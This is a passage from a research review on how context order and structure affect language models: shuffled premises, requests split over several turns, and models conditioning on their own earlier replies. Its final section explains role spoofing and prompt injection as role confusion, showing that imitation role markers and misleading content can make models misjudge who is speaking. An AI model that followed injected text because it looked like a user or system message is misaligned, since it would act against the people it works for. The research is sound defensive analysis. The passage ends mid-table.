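Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, seem to find that premise order matters little. They listed up to 1,023 statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while also rewording them ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by another 9 to 11 points. But the original prompts were already in random order, so they compared one shuffle with another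 and did not test whether shuffling statements out of proof order lowers accuracy. A model can also answer these questions from a single statement about one of the two people, without following the chain.

In other tests, reordering had moderate effects, sometimes hurting results and sometimes improving them. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered the reasoning model QwQ 32B's score by 6.7 points on family-relationship puzzles and 3.7 on seating puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) finds that clause order affected results on every type of problem tested, and that shuffling improved results on one type by separating clauses that formed a misleading pattern. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit common human fallacies.

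Order matters little when the reasoning is already in the prompt. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models could extract the answer from a supplied chain of reasoning almost as well when its lines were randomly shuffled.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to run a prompt in every order and average the probabilities of each answer. The result cannot depend on the order, but n items have n! orders, which is 24 for four options and about 3.6 million for ten passages. A practical alternative is to sample k orders, which takes k times the compute of a single run. The random error of the average shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Rotating the items so that each occupies every position once takes only n runs. This cancels a general preference for a position, but not the effects of which items are adjacent.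 Averaging also can't correct a model that is wrong in most orders.

An option that takes less compute is to repeat the prompt, so that tokens in the second copy can attend to everything in the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition significantly improved results in only five of 28 combinations and significantly worsened them in one.

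Repetition doubles the memory the model needs for the prompt and quadruples the computation for attention while reading it, according to *PARTREP* (2026). The paper's method repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict, and keeps most of the gain with 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation of full repetition.

Reasoning before answering also reduces order effects, but it takes time and tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position in thinking mode. Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on their original prompts rose from 77% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort, using an average of about 2,000 extra tokens per answer. Reasoning does not remove order effects completely, since three of the four models in the table above had it switched on and still lost 20 to 56 points when the request was among unanswered questions.

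Order-invariant attention changes the model's computation instead of the prompt. PINE (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets passages attend to each other in both directions and sets their relative positions by the strength of that attention instead of their order in the prompt. Set-based prompting similarly changes the attention mask and the position encodings. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) notes that such changes put the model in conditions it did not meet in training, which can lower its performance. It also notes that users of closed models cannot make these changes. Someone must also decide which items are interchangeable. In the Codex session with two messages about the current folder, the order indicates which message is current, so removing the order would remove that information.

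A model may not need to process reordered premises identically to give the same answer. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models shuffled rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for G(F(3)). The more accurate models represented different orders of the same rules more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. This is only a correlation, and on the hardest version of the task it became inconclusive after Tao controlled for model size.

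A model can be trained directly to give the same answer whatever the order. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tried fine-tuning on eight shuffled copies of each example. They measured consistency as the share of eight orders that produced a model's most common answer. Llama-3.2-3B partly learned to give the same wrong answer across orders. Its consistency on questions with retrieved passages rose from 81% to 86%, but its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.3%. On maths problems, consistency rose by two points and accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.4%.

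Their own method, DGAO, uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. The model answers each question in several orders and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then receives the score

α(group average − batch average) + (1 − α)(reward − group average),

where the group is all orders of one question, the batch is all questions in that training step, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the batch average is 0.5, a question that the model gets right in every order scores +0.5α each time, and one that it always gets wrong scores −0.5α. If it is right in half of the orders, the first term is zero, and the second rewards the right answers and penalises the wrong ones. Consistency therefore pays only when the answers are right. Chu and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and consistency on retrieval, maths and classification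 tasks.

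## Spreading one request over several turns

People often send a model part of a request, read the reply, and then add what they left out. The kettle customer might first ask whether she can return something, then say that it is a kettle, then say that she bought it on 2 May. After her last message, the context contains everything a single complete question would have contained, plus the model's replies to the incomplete versions.

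### Splitting a request into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models do when a request is spread over several turns. They took problems with known answers and split each into pieces, or shards, which the user reveals over several turns in a "sharded conversation". In one, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, but a model that ignores melting because the user hasn't mentioned it yet will answer three.

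A language model split and reworded each problem, and the researchers reviewed every set of pieces by hand. The first piece states the general goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. The researchers also tested each problem with its pieces listed in a single message, both in order and shuffled, and dropped it if either version scored below 80% of the original's score.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the last reply. The model under test gets no notice in its context that more details will follow. Whenever the model attempts an answer, software scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The final score is that of the best attempt. This favours the sharded conversation, because the model gets several attempts and credit for a lucky early guess.

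The main control gives the model all the pieces as a list in one message. The wording is the same as in the conversation, so any drop in score from the control to the conversation comes from spreading the pieces over turns. The table shows average scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Original message | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97 | 96 | 68 |
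| Write a database query | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Call a program's functions | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 31 | 32 | 25 |

### How large the drop is

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse on every task when the pieces of a request came over several turns, with an average relative drop of 39%. When the same pieces came as a list in one turn, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

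To divide the drop into lost ability and lost reliability, the researchers ran each problem ten times and compared percentiles of the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

"Unreliability" here includes more than random variation between runs. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong, and two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model that solved a problem ten times out of ten in one message but three times out of ten over several turns would show no loss of aptitude, so the drop would count as unreliability.

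Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user did not remove the unreliability. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it was 3 to 7 points when the original request came in one message and about 30 when it was spread over several turns. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Using more than one turn mattered more than how many turns there were. In a separate test on 31 complex problems, the same two models were much less reliable when the researchers split a problem into just two pieces.

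### Results for newer models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the four right-or-wrong tasks with the pieces in a logical order. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 91% to 48.5% (the paper prints the higher figure as 92.7%, but its task scores average 91%). DeepSeek-V3.2, in reasoning mode, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

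The drop is smaller for factual questions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require combining several facts over several turns and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 and some much older ones. The average score fell by 17% without retrieval, by 11.7% when the software searched for documents using all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched using only the latest message. Some of the loss with retrieval occurred because the search found worse documents for the reworded questions.

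These answers are short, and a new clue may change little of what the model has already written, but a new requirement for a program may mean rewriting all of it. Laban and colleagues expected performance to drop most on tasks that can require such rewriting.

### Three explanations

Laban and colleagues' main explanation is that models answer too early. These answers contain guesses about missing details, and the guesses stay in the context after the real details arrive. In maths and coding, the average score was 31% when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64% when it did so in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the test may inflate it because a conversation ends as soon as the model is right, so a correct first attempt always comes in the last turn.

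When a request was spread over several turns, models' successive attempts at the same problem grew longer, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message. This suggests that the models added to their old answers instead of starting again.

The researchers also tried ending the conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restating every piece of the request. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 91% when it got the list of pieces with no conversation before it. Since the final message contained all the information, something in the earlier turns must have lowered the score. Experiments that remove or edit the model's replies test this more directly.

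Liu and colleagues argue instead that models misjudge what the user means. When details are missing, a model assumes what an average user would want, which is reasonable given that its training rewards helpful answers. If the user then continues without objecting, the model takes this as agreement. They express the probability of a response R in a context C as a sum over possible intentions I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C).

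P(R | I) reflects how well the model carries out a known intention, and P(I | C) is the probability it assigns to that intention given the context C. On this account, spreading a request over several turns lowers P(I | C) for the user's actual intention but leaves P(R | I) unchanged.

They tested this by adding a mediator, another language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and sends only that to the assistant. GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. GPT-4o-mini gained 20 points with the mediator, but only one with an ordinary summary and three with a system that stores facts about the user.

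If premature answers were the cause, we would expect the same result, because the mediator also removes them. One of its guidelines is to take details only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". By the end of a sharded conversation, the context contains every detail, and models do well with the same pieces in a list. Liu and colleagues' other argument, that a model cannot infer details absent from the context, therefore does not apply at that point.

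Their stronger criticism is that the simulated user rarely corrects a wrong assumption. A real user who read "three hours" might point out at once that snowballs melt, so some of the measured drop may depend on having a user who doesn't object.

Weak use of the middle turns has the least support as a general cause of the loss. In the summary task, each turn added new documents. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. After two turns, citations were evenly divided. Unreliability is already high in two-turn conversations, which have no middle, though neglect of the middle may add to the loss in longer ones.

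### Answer options over successive turns

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, spread the answer options, rather than the question, over several turns. They gave 17 models medical questions from two exam datasets and a set of published clinical cases. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. If it chose correctly, the researchers suggested another wrong option in the next message and asked whether it would stick or switch, and so on until the options ran out. The model got credit only if it kept the right answer throughout.

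On MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, average accuracy fell from 57% when all the options were in one message to 41% when they were spread over several turns. GPT-5.2's accuracy barely changed, from 90.5% to 89.8%, while GPT-4o's fell from 85.5% to 80%.

Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for much of the average drop. They kept the right answer on about 6% of MedQA questions and 13% of the others. Tossing a coin at every turn would give 6.25% over four turns and 12.5% over three, so something other than medical judgement probably determined their replies. Without these three models, the average drop on MedQA is about 7.5 points instead of 16.

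The design also lowers scores in ways unrelated to how models handle turns. Each turn is another chance to fail, so a model that was right 90% of the time at each of four turns would be right at all four on only 66% of questions. Each later message also suggests a wrong answer, so the scores reflect both the effect of successive turns and the model's tendency to agree with users.

In another version, Guo and colleagues removed the right option, so the model had to choose "None of the above" and stick with it. GPT-5.2 did so on 69.5% of MedQA questions and about 49% of the others. The average model did so on 20% to 25%. They report that abstention fell by 32 points on MedQA, but the single-message figures in their abstention table are the same as the accuracy figures, so the true size of the drop is unclear.

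They also tested whether models that had abstained would accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 switched to the suggested option 93% of the time when it was right and 4% of the time when it was wrong. The averages for all models were 66% and 36%. Most models could distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but the Qwen 3 models with 8 billion or more parameters accepted both equally often.

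### Changing the order of the turns

None of these experiments compares the same turns in different orders. The evidence on that question is very thin.

Paruchuri and colleagues put the dialogue-turn results of the FACET-PROBE audit in an appendix, leaving them out of the main analysis because the scoring methods were too different to combine. Accuracy on MultiChallenge was too low to interpret, at 0.7% even without reordering. On artificial dialogues made from factual questions, the two Gemini models had flip rates of 8.5% to 18.5%. When two language models judged whether the content of replies had changed, in samples from MultiChallenge and another benchmark, the rates were 50% to 85%. These judges agreed only moderately beyond chance (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). There was no usable same-input control, so it's unclear how many of the changes were due to order.

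In an older study, *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found that shuffling the earlier turns of a dialogue had little effect on transformers. They measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the actual next reply (1 is perfect). Shuffling raised transformers' perplexity by 0.4 to 1.2 points on four datasets, from starting values between 1 and 41. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, were usually more sensitive. On restaurant-booking dialogues, their perplexity rose from just over 1 to more than 40.

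The transformers in that study had two layers, and the four datasets contained only about 1,000 to 13,000 dialogues each. Shuffling the words inside every message also had little effect on the models, so they were probably ignoring much of the history. The study is weak evidence about current models.

Two separate studies of sharded conversations offer the closest thing to a modern comparison. GPT-4o-mini averaged 50.4% on four tasks when Laban and colleagues' simulated user chose the order of the pieces, and 53.6% when Liu and colleagues used a logical order. With the logical order, it scored 12 points higher on database queries and 7 points lower on function calls. The studies differed in other ways, including the number of runs, so order may not explain these differences. Laban and colleagues had also removed problems that were sensitive to the order of the pieces in a list.

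Other work chooses an order without testing its effect on answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reveals the pieces in random order, while Handa and Azad keep them in sequence because later clues refer to earlier ones. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) shuffled the exchanges in 10,000 training dialogues, which lowered a score for consistency between turns only slightly, from 0.599 to 0.596. That result concerns training data and doesn't show how a trained model responds to a reordered context.

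Shuffling an ordinary conversation can change its meaning, since a reply may end up before the message it answers. A cleaner test would use user messages that make sense in any order, put the same neutral reply after each, and rerun every order unchanged as a control, but none of these studies does all three.

### Training that closes the gap

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to do as well over several turns as they already did with a single message. They first fine-tuned each model on maths problems split into pieces across turns. In the training examples, the model waited or asked for a missing detail until the last piece arrived, then answered. These final answers were correct ones the model itself had given when shown the pieces as a list.

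They then used the model as its own teacher. The original model answers the list, and the model in training receives the same pieces over several turns, with its own replies in between. At each token of the original model's answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two assign to the next token. Training reduces the average difference,

L = (1/|Y|) Σ D(p_list, p_turns),

where Y is the set of token positions in the answer and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Both versions have the same information, so the difference comes from how it is arranged.

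The table shows accuracy on maths problems not used in training. The last column gives the fraction by which training reduced the original gap between list and turns.

| Model | List, before training | Turns, before | Turns, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
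| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

The four larger models lost at most 4.4 points on single messages, but the smallest lost 7.6 points on the list. With up to 201 further examples, the training also carried over to other tasks. Phi-4 rose from 38.5% to 82.2% on database queries, close to the 85% it originally scored with the list.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to wait was enough on its own to raise its score from 44.7% to 55.6%, closing about 40% of the gap. This fits the early-answer explanation. The fine-tuned model tended to wait too long, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Methods that left the model unchanged, such as an instruction to wait or a judge that blocked premature answers, helped little or made things worse.

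Liu and colleagues had argued that better training alone could not close the gap. Chen and colleagues closed most of it on the same benchmark without a mediator, though their models may have partly learned the habits of the simulated user, which was cooperative and never changed its mind. In a small additional test where the user gave false values and later corrected them, the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as before. Chen and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on about 100 maths problems, so we don't yet know whether the method works as well on the largest models.

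## The model's own earlier replies as context

A model's replies become part of the context for its later ones. Suppose the kettle customer first asks only whether she can return something. The assistant has no policy passage in its context yet and guesses that she has 14 days. By the time she gives the purchase date, the context may hold both the shop's 30-day rule and the invented 14 days, with nothing to mark the latter as a guess. If the model relies on the guess, the next reply repeats it, and the context then contains it twice.

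*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier errors. The models it tested looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running sum over many turns. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in the history caused further errors regardless of model size, but a thinking mode removed the effect. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma3 12B a great deal, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

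Models also copy particular mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the context of seven open-weight models, either as the user's errors or as the assistant's. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of these planted errors. Some matches would occur by chance, since each question has only three wrong options. But the planted errors were chosen at random, so many were probably not mistakes the models would have made unprompted. Seeing an answer also made the models more confident, even when the answer was wrong.

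### Leaving replies out of real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need their earlier replies in ordinary conversations. They used 300 recorded chats of five to ten rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. They selected the chats using mathematical and programming keywords, though the chats also covered writing and policy. From the second round on, GPT-5.2 and three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answered each user message with the full history and with four reduced versions. One version replaced every earlier reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]" and included a system message explaining what it meant.

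GPT-5 judged which response was better and which stayed closer to the topic. The table shows how many models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one, meaning that the reduced history was not significantly worse or that the confidence intervals were within ten points of each other.

| What the model received besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
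| All user messages, each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, each reply replaced by the placeholder | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Leaving out the replies entirely made some later responses worse, though a one-sentence trace of each reply was usually enough. The effect depended on what the user asked. About 36% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own, and Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 answered these about equally well with and without the replies. For follow-up messages, responses written without the replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Some follow-ups, such as a request to use another programming language, can be answered from the user's messages alone. Others require the earlier reply, as when a user who had asked for references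 wrote "The second one is not working", which the model can't interpret without the list.

The old replies in this test came from the recorded chats, not from the models being tested. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better when those replies were left out. When the judge saw only the user's messages, it often rated the two versions about equally, so its other ratings may have favoured responses that continued the transcript it was shown.

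Huang and colleagues also give examples of what they call context pollution, where an earlier reply harms a later one. In one case, Qwen3 wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators. The user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract, and the model mentioned both in the abstract. It left them out when the earlier reply was not in its context.

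Another example is less convincing. A user asked the model to reflect on its response, and the model wrote a second tutorial much like the first. The answer it wrote without its earlier replies in context scored better, but in that case the model had no response to reflect on.

Maths answers can be checked without a judge. On 103 of the maths problems that Laban and colleagues had split over several turns, omitting the model's earlier replies recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the split.

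### Neutralising every reply

In the Turn Surgery study, Li and colleagues ran the six tasks from Laban and colleagues on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Spreading a request over several turns lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 (Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen). They then replaced all the model's earlier replies in each recorded conversation with "Acknowledged", which they call neutralisation, and had the model write the final reply again.

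Neutralisation raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 is about a seventh of the average loss from spreading the request over turns. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short placeholder and 0.068 with one as long as the original reply, so the improvement does not seem to come from shortening the history.

The average is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Neutralisation raised scores on function calls by 0.223, with gains for all five models, but lowered them on programming by 0.133. DeepSeek lost 0.149 across the tasks, while the other four models gained. One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that an earlier program is a useful draft, whereas an early function call may mostly contain guessed values, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

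On the four right-or-wrong tasks, 303 (51%) of the 595 conversations that had ended in failure succeeded after neutralisation. Of the 1,329 that had ended in success, 195 (15%) failed. Some of these outcomes would have changed if the model had just answered again, so both figures include more than the effect of removing the replies.

### Editing one reply at a time

Turn Surgery neutralises one of the model's replies instead of all of them. Li and colleagues applied it to conversations in which the model had done well when given the full request in one message but worse over several turns. From 977 such conversations, they chose up to eight for each combination of model and task. They tried 1,440 edits on the 237 they chose.

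In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score. In 76 of the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, a single edit turned failure into success. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of edits made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% did harm. An edit's benefit had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the last user message (−0.005).

The 63.7% can't tell us how often old replies spoil a conversation, because Li and colleagues chose the 977 eligible cases, about a third of those with complete scores, for having gone badly. A case with a score of zero can only improve or stay the same. Each conversation also had about six edits, and one success was enough for it to count. If regenerating the later replies without any edit had a 10% chance of fixing a conversation, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of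 cases.

The unedited replays of 40 Qwen3-14B conversations control for chance, because they give the unedited version a second attempt too. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 127 did the same and 35 did worse, for an average gain of 0.085. Individual replies therefore affect the outcome, but the control does not give a corrected value for the 63.7%.

In the same 40 conversations, neutralising all the replies at once gained 0.358 over answering again with the history unchanged. A guess that appears in several replies may remain in the context when only one is removed, which would explain why the combined edit gained so much more. These conversations were again selected failures from the model with the largest loss, so the figure is compatible with the average of 0.027 over all conversations.

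### Earlier replies in video tasks

A model that answers questions about a video can check an earlier guess against the frames, which remain in its context. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents a loss of accuracy when clues arrive over several turns. They wrote 10,023 questions about 6,822 videos. Each question had two to seven true clues that together identified one object or moment. Eighteen models received 24 frames at the start, followed by the clues as a paragraph in one message, as a list in one message, or one per turn. Models kept 97% of their single-paragraph accuracy when the clues came as a list and 75% when they came one per turn.

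On a subset of 3,218 questions, deleting the model's earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy for all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion also moves the remaining text closer together, which could explain the gain. To rule this out, Suresh and colleagues hid the replies from the model's attention while leaving all other tokens at their original positions. The table shows average accuracy for four models, with the last column calculated from the other three.

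| Model | One message | Several turns | Several turns, replies hidden | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 31.3% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1% | 44.5% | 49.7% | 68% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 34.6% | 43.6% | 58% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 57.0% | 40.2% | 52.8% | 75% |

For three of these models, the replies account for more than half of the loss. The rest must have another cause, such as splitting the clues into separate messages.

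With the old replies in context, the models also made less use of the video. Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that contained the evidence or an equal number of other frames. When all the clues came in one message, greying out the evidence frames lowered scores by an average of 15 points more than greying out the others. When the clues came over several turns, the difference was 5.7 points, and deleting the old replies raised it to 13.7. Using an earlier reply instead of the frames is not always a mistake, because the reply may record a correct observation.

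Models dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after four or more wrong turns in a row. Harder questions also produce longer runs of errors, so repetition may not be what makes wrong answers persist. In a more direct test, planting the same wrong answer in every earlier reply lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 44.6% to 15.7%, but that of GPT-4.1 only from 48.2% to 46%.

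The stronger models were also better at giving up an answer that a new clue had ruled out. GPT-5.4 repeated such an answer 15% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Performance dropped the least from receiving clues over several turns in the two models that reasoned before answering, o3 and Grok-4.3. That fits the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, although reasoning models had no such advantage in Laban and colleagues' text tasks.

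Liu and colleagues had objected that simulated users rarely correct a wrong assumption. In a test on 150 of the video questions, just before the final clue, the user told the model that its earlier answer was wrong. This raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 11.3 points, about as much as deleting its earlier replies did. For Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1, the gain was 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

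A neutral placeholder can itself lower accuracy. Replacing each reply with "Noted." helped four of the six models but cut Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy from 20.8% to 7.9%. The model copied "Noted." as its final answer on 2,126 of the 3,218 questions. Similar copying could have contributed to the losses Li and colleagues saw with "Acknowledged", for example in DeepSeek.

### Which replies to keep

The tests with split requests are favourable to deletion because the user's messages contain every detail of the task, so removing the model's replies removes no necessary facts. When real users refer to what the assistant wrote, the reply becomes part of the request. Even in the split-request tests, four of the five models wrote worse programs without their earlier drafts. Deleting every reply is therefore a poor general rule, but keeping the full transcript isn't necessarily safe either.

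Ideally, a harness would drop the guesses and keep the replies that later messages depend on. In the kettle conversation, it would remove the invented figure of 14 days but keep the assistant's confirmation of the purchase date, especially if the customer's own message had already been cut. Recency helps identify which replies to keep, since Huang and colleagues found that the last exchange is often enough to understand the next message, but it is almost no help in identifying which replies are doing harm.

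No tested method reliably identifies the harmful replies in advance. Turn Surgery finds them only after the conversation has ended and someone has scored it. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention to each reply did not distinguish replies worth editing from those that made no difference.

Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide at each turn whether to include the model's earlier replies. Its choices matched or beat the full history on 88% to 93% of turns and used 38% to 49% fewer tokens. But ties counted as successes, and the classifier predicted the judge's preference only weakly (an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). Much of its success may come from turns where the earlier replies made no difference.

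Their classifier also makes a single choice for all the replies, although a follow-up often needs just one of them. Cutting each reply to a sentence avoids that choice and did better than the placeholder in their tests. However, any such edit stops the provider from reusing its computation for the text that follows, which offsets some of the saving in tokens.

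## How a model tells who is speaking

A model can use both the role markers that the chat template puts around a text and the text's style and content as cues to its source. Short requests usually come from users, for example, while JSON, a format for structured data, usually comes from tools. In the kettle conversation, the harness can send the returns passage as a user message or as a tool message. The role markers change with that choice, but the passage reads like a policy document either way.

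The markers are the more reliable cue because modern templates build message boundaries from special tokens that cannot occur inside a message. If a user types a marker's name, the software converts it into several ordinary tokens. To find the role of any text, a model only has to look back to the last real opening marker and read the role name after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) shows mathematically that a transformer with just two layers can do this.

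With different weights, the same small network can infer the role from content instead. It gives each token x the score

ℓ(x) = log(P_user(x) / P_tool(x)),

where the two probabilities are how often x occurs in user messages and in tool output, and averages the scores of nearby tokens. If "please" is four times as common in user messages, it scores about +1.4. If a curly bracket is ten times as common in tool output, it scores about −2.3. A positive average means "user".

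A third possible rule is to read the role name after anything that looks like an opening marker, real or not. When no message contains an imitation marker, this rule gives the same answers as the correct one. The content of a message usually points to the same role too. Training on ordinary conversations therefore does little to favour the correct rule.

### Reading roles from a model's vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. For each category, it multiplies the numbers in a token's vector by learned weights and adds up the results. For roles, it turns these sums into probabilities:

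P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where h is the token's vector, w_r and b_r are the learned weights and constant for role r, and the sum runs over all roles. If a probe works on new text, the vectors contain information about the role in a form that is easy to extract.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wanted a probe that had learned only the effect of role markers. In ordinary conversations the markers and the style agree, so a probe trained on them could learn either one. They therefore trained it on passages of web text, each wrapped in turn in the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the same passages appeared under every role, the probe could not use their content to tell the roles apart.

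They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using vectors from the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. They tested three versions of the conversation, one with its correct markers, one with no markers, and one with everything inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to each text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user |
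|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The markers made almost no difference. When the reasoning was marked as user text, the probe gave it only a 2% probability of being user text.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on messages from 200 real conversations with four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. With correct markers, the probability that user messages came from a user was between 84% and 99.7%, depending on the model. With tool markers, it was between 76% and 88%, and the probability that the messages came from a tool never exceeded 20%. For system text, position was the main cue. The probability that text was system text fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, and inserting system markers had no effect.

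Ye and colleagues' results show that style outweighs role markers in the model's internal representations when the two conflict, at least along the directions that their probes use. But the markers must leave some trace in those representations, or the probes could not have learned to tell roles apart. Ye and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the representations do not preserve role boundaries.

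### Content against structure

Edelman and colleagues tested the two cues separately. They put a conversation in the context, chose a short snippet that occurred only once, and asked the model whether the message containing it was a tool result. To test content, they merged several real messages into one, so that some of the text no longer matched its marked role. To test structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added ordinary text that resembled markers.

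Models differed in which cue misled them. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they don't show that any model gives the cues a fixed relative weight.

To see how training affects this, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations in which each role had its own distribution of words. After ordinary training on correctly marked conversations, the networks attended mostly to nearby content, and misleading content caused errors. Further training on examples with misleading content corrected these errors, but the networks then attended to role names without distinguishing real markers from imitations.

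Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B had a similarly narrow effect. The table shows how often the model identified the role correctly on kinds of examples not included in training.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
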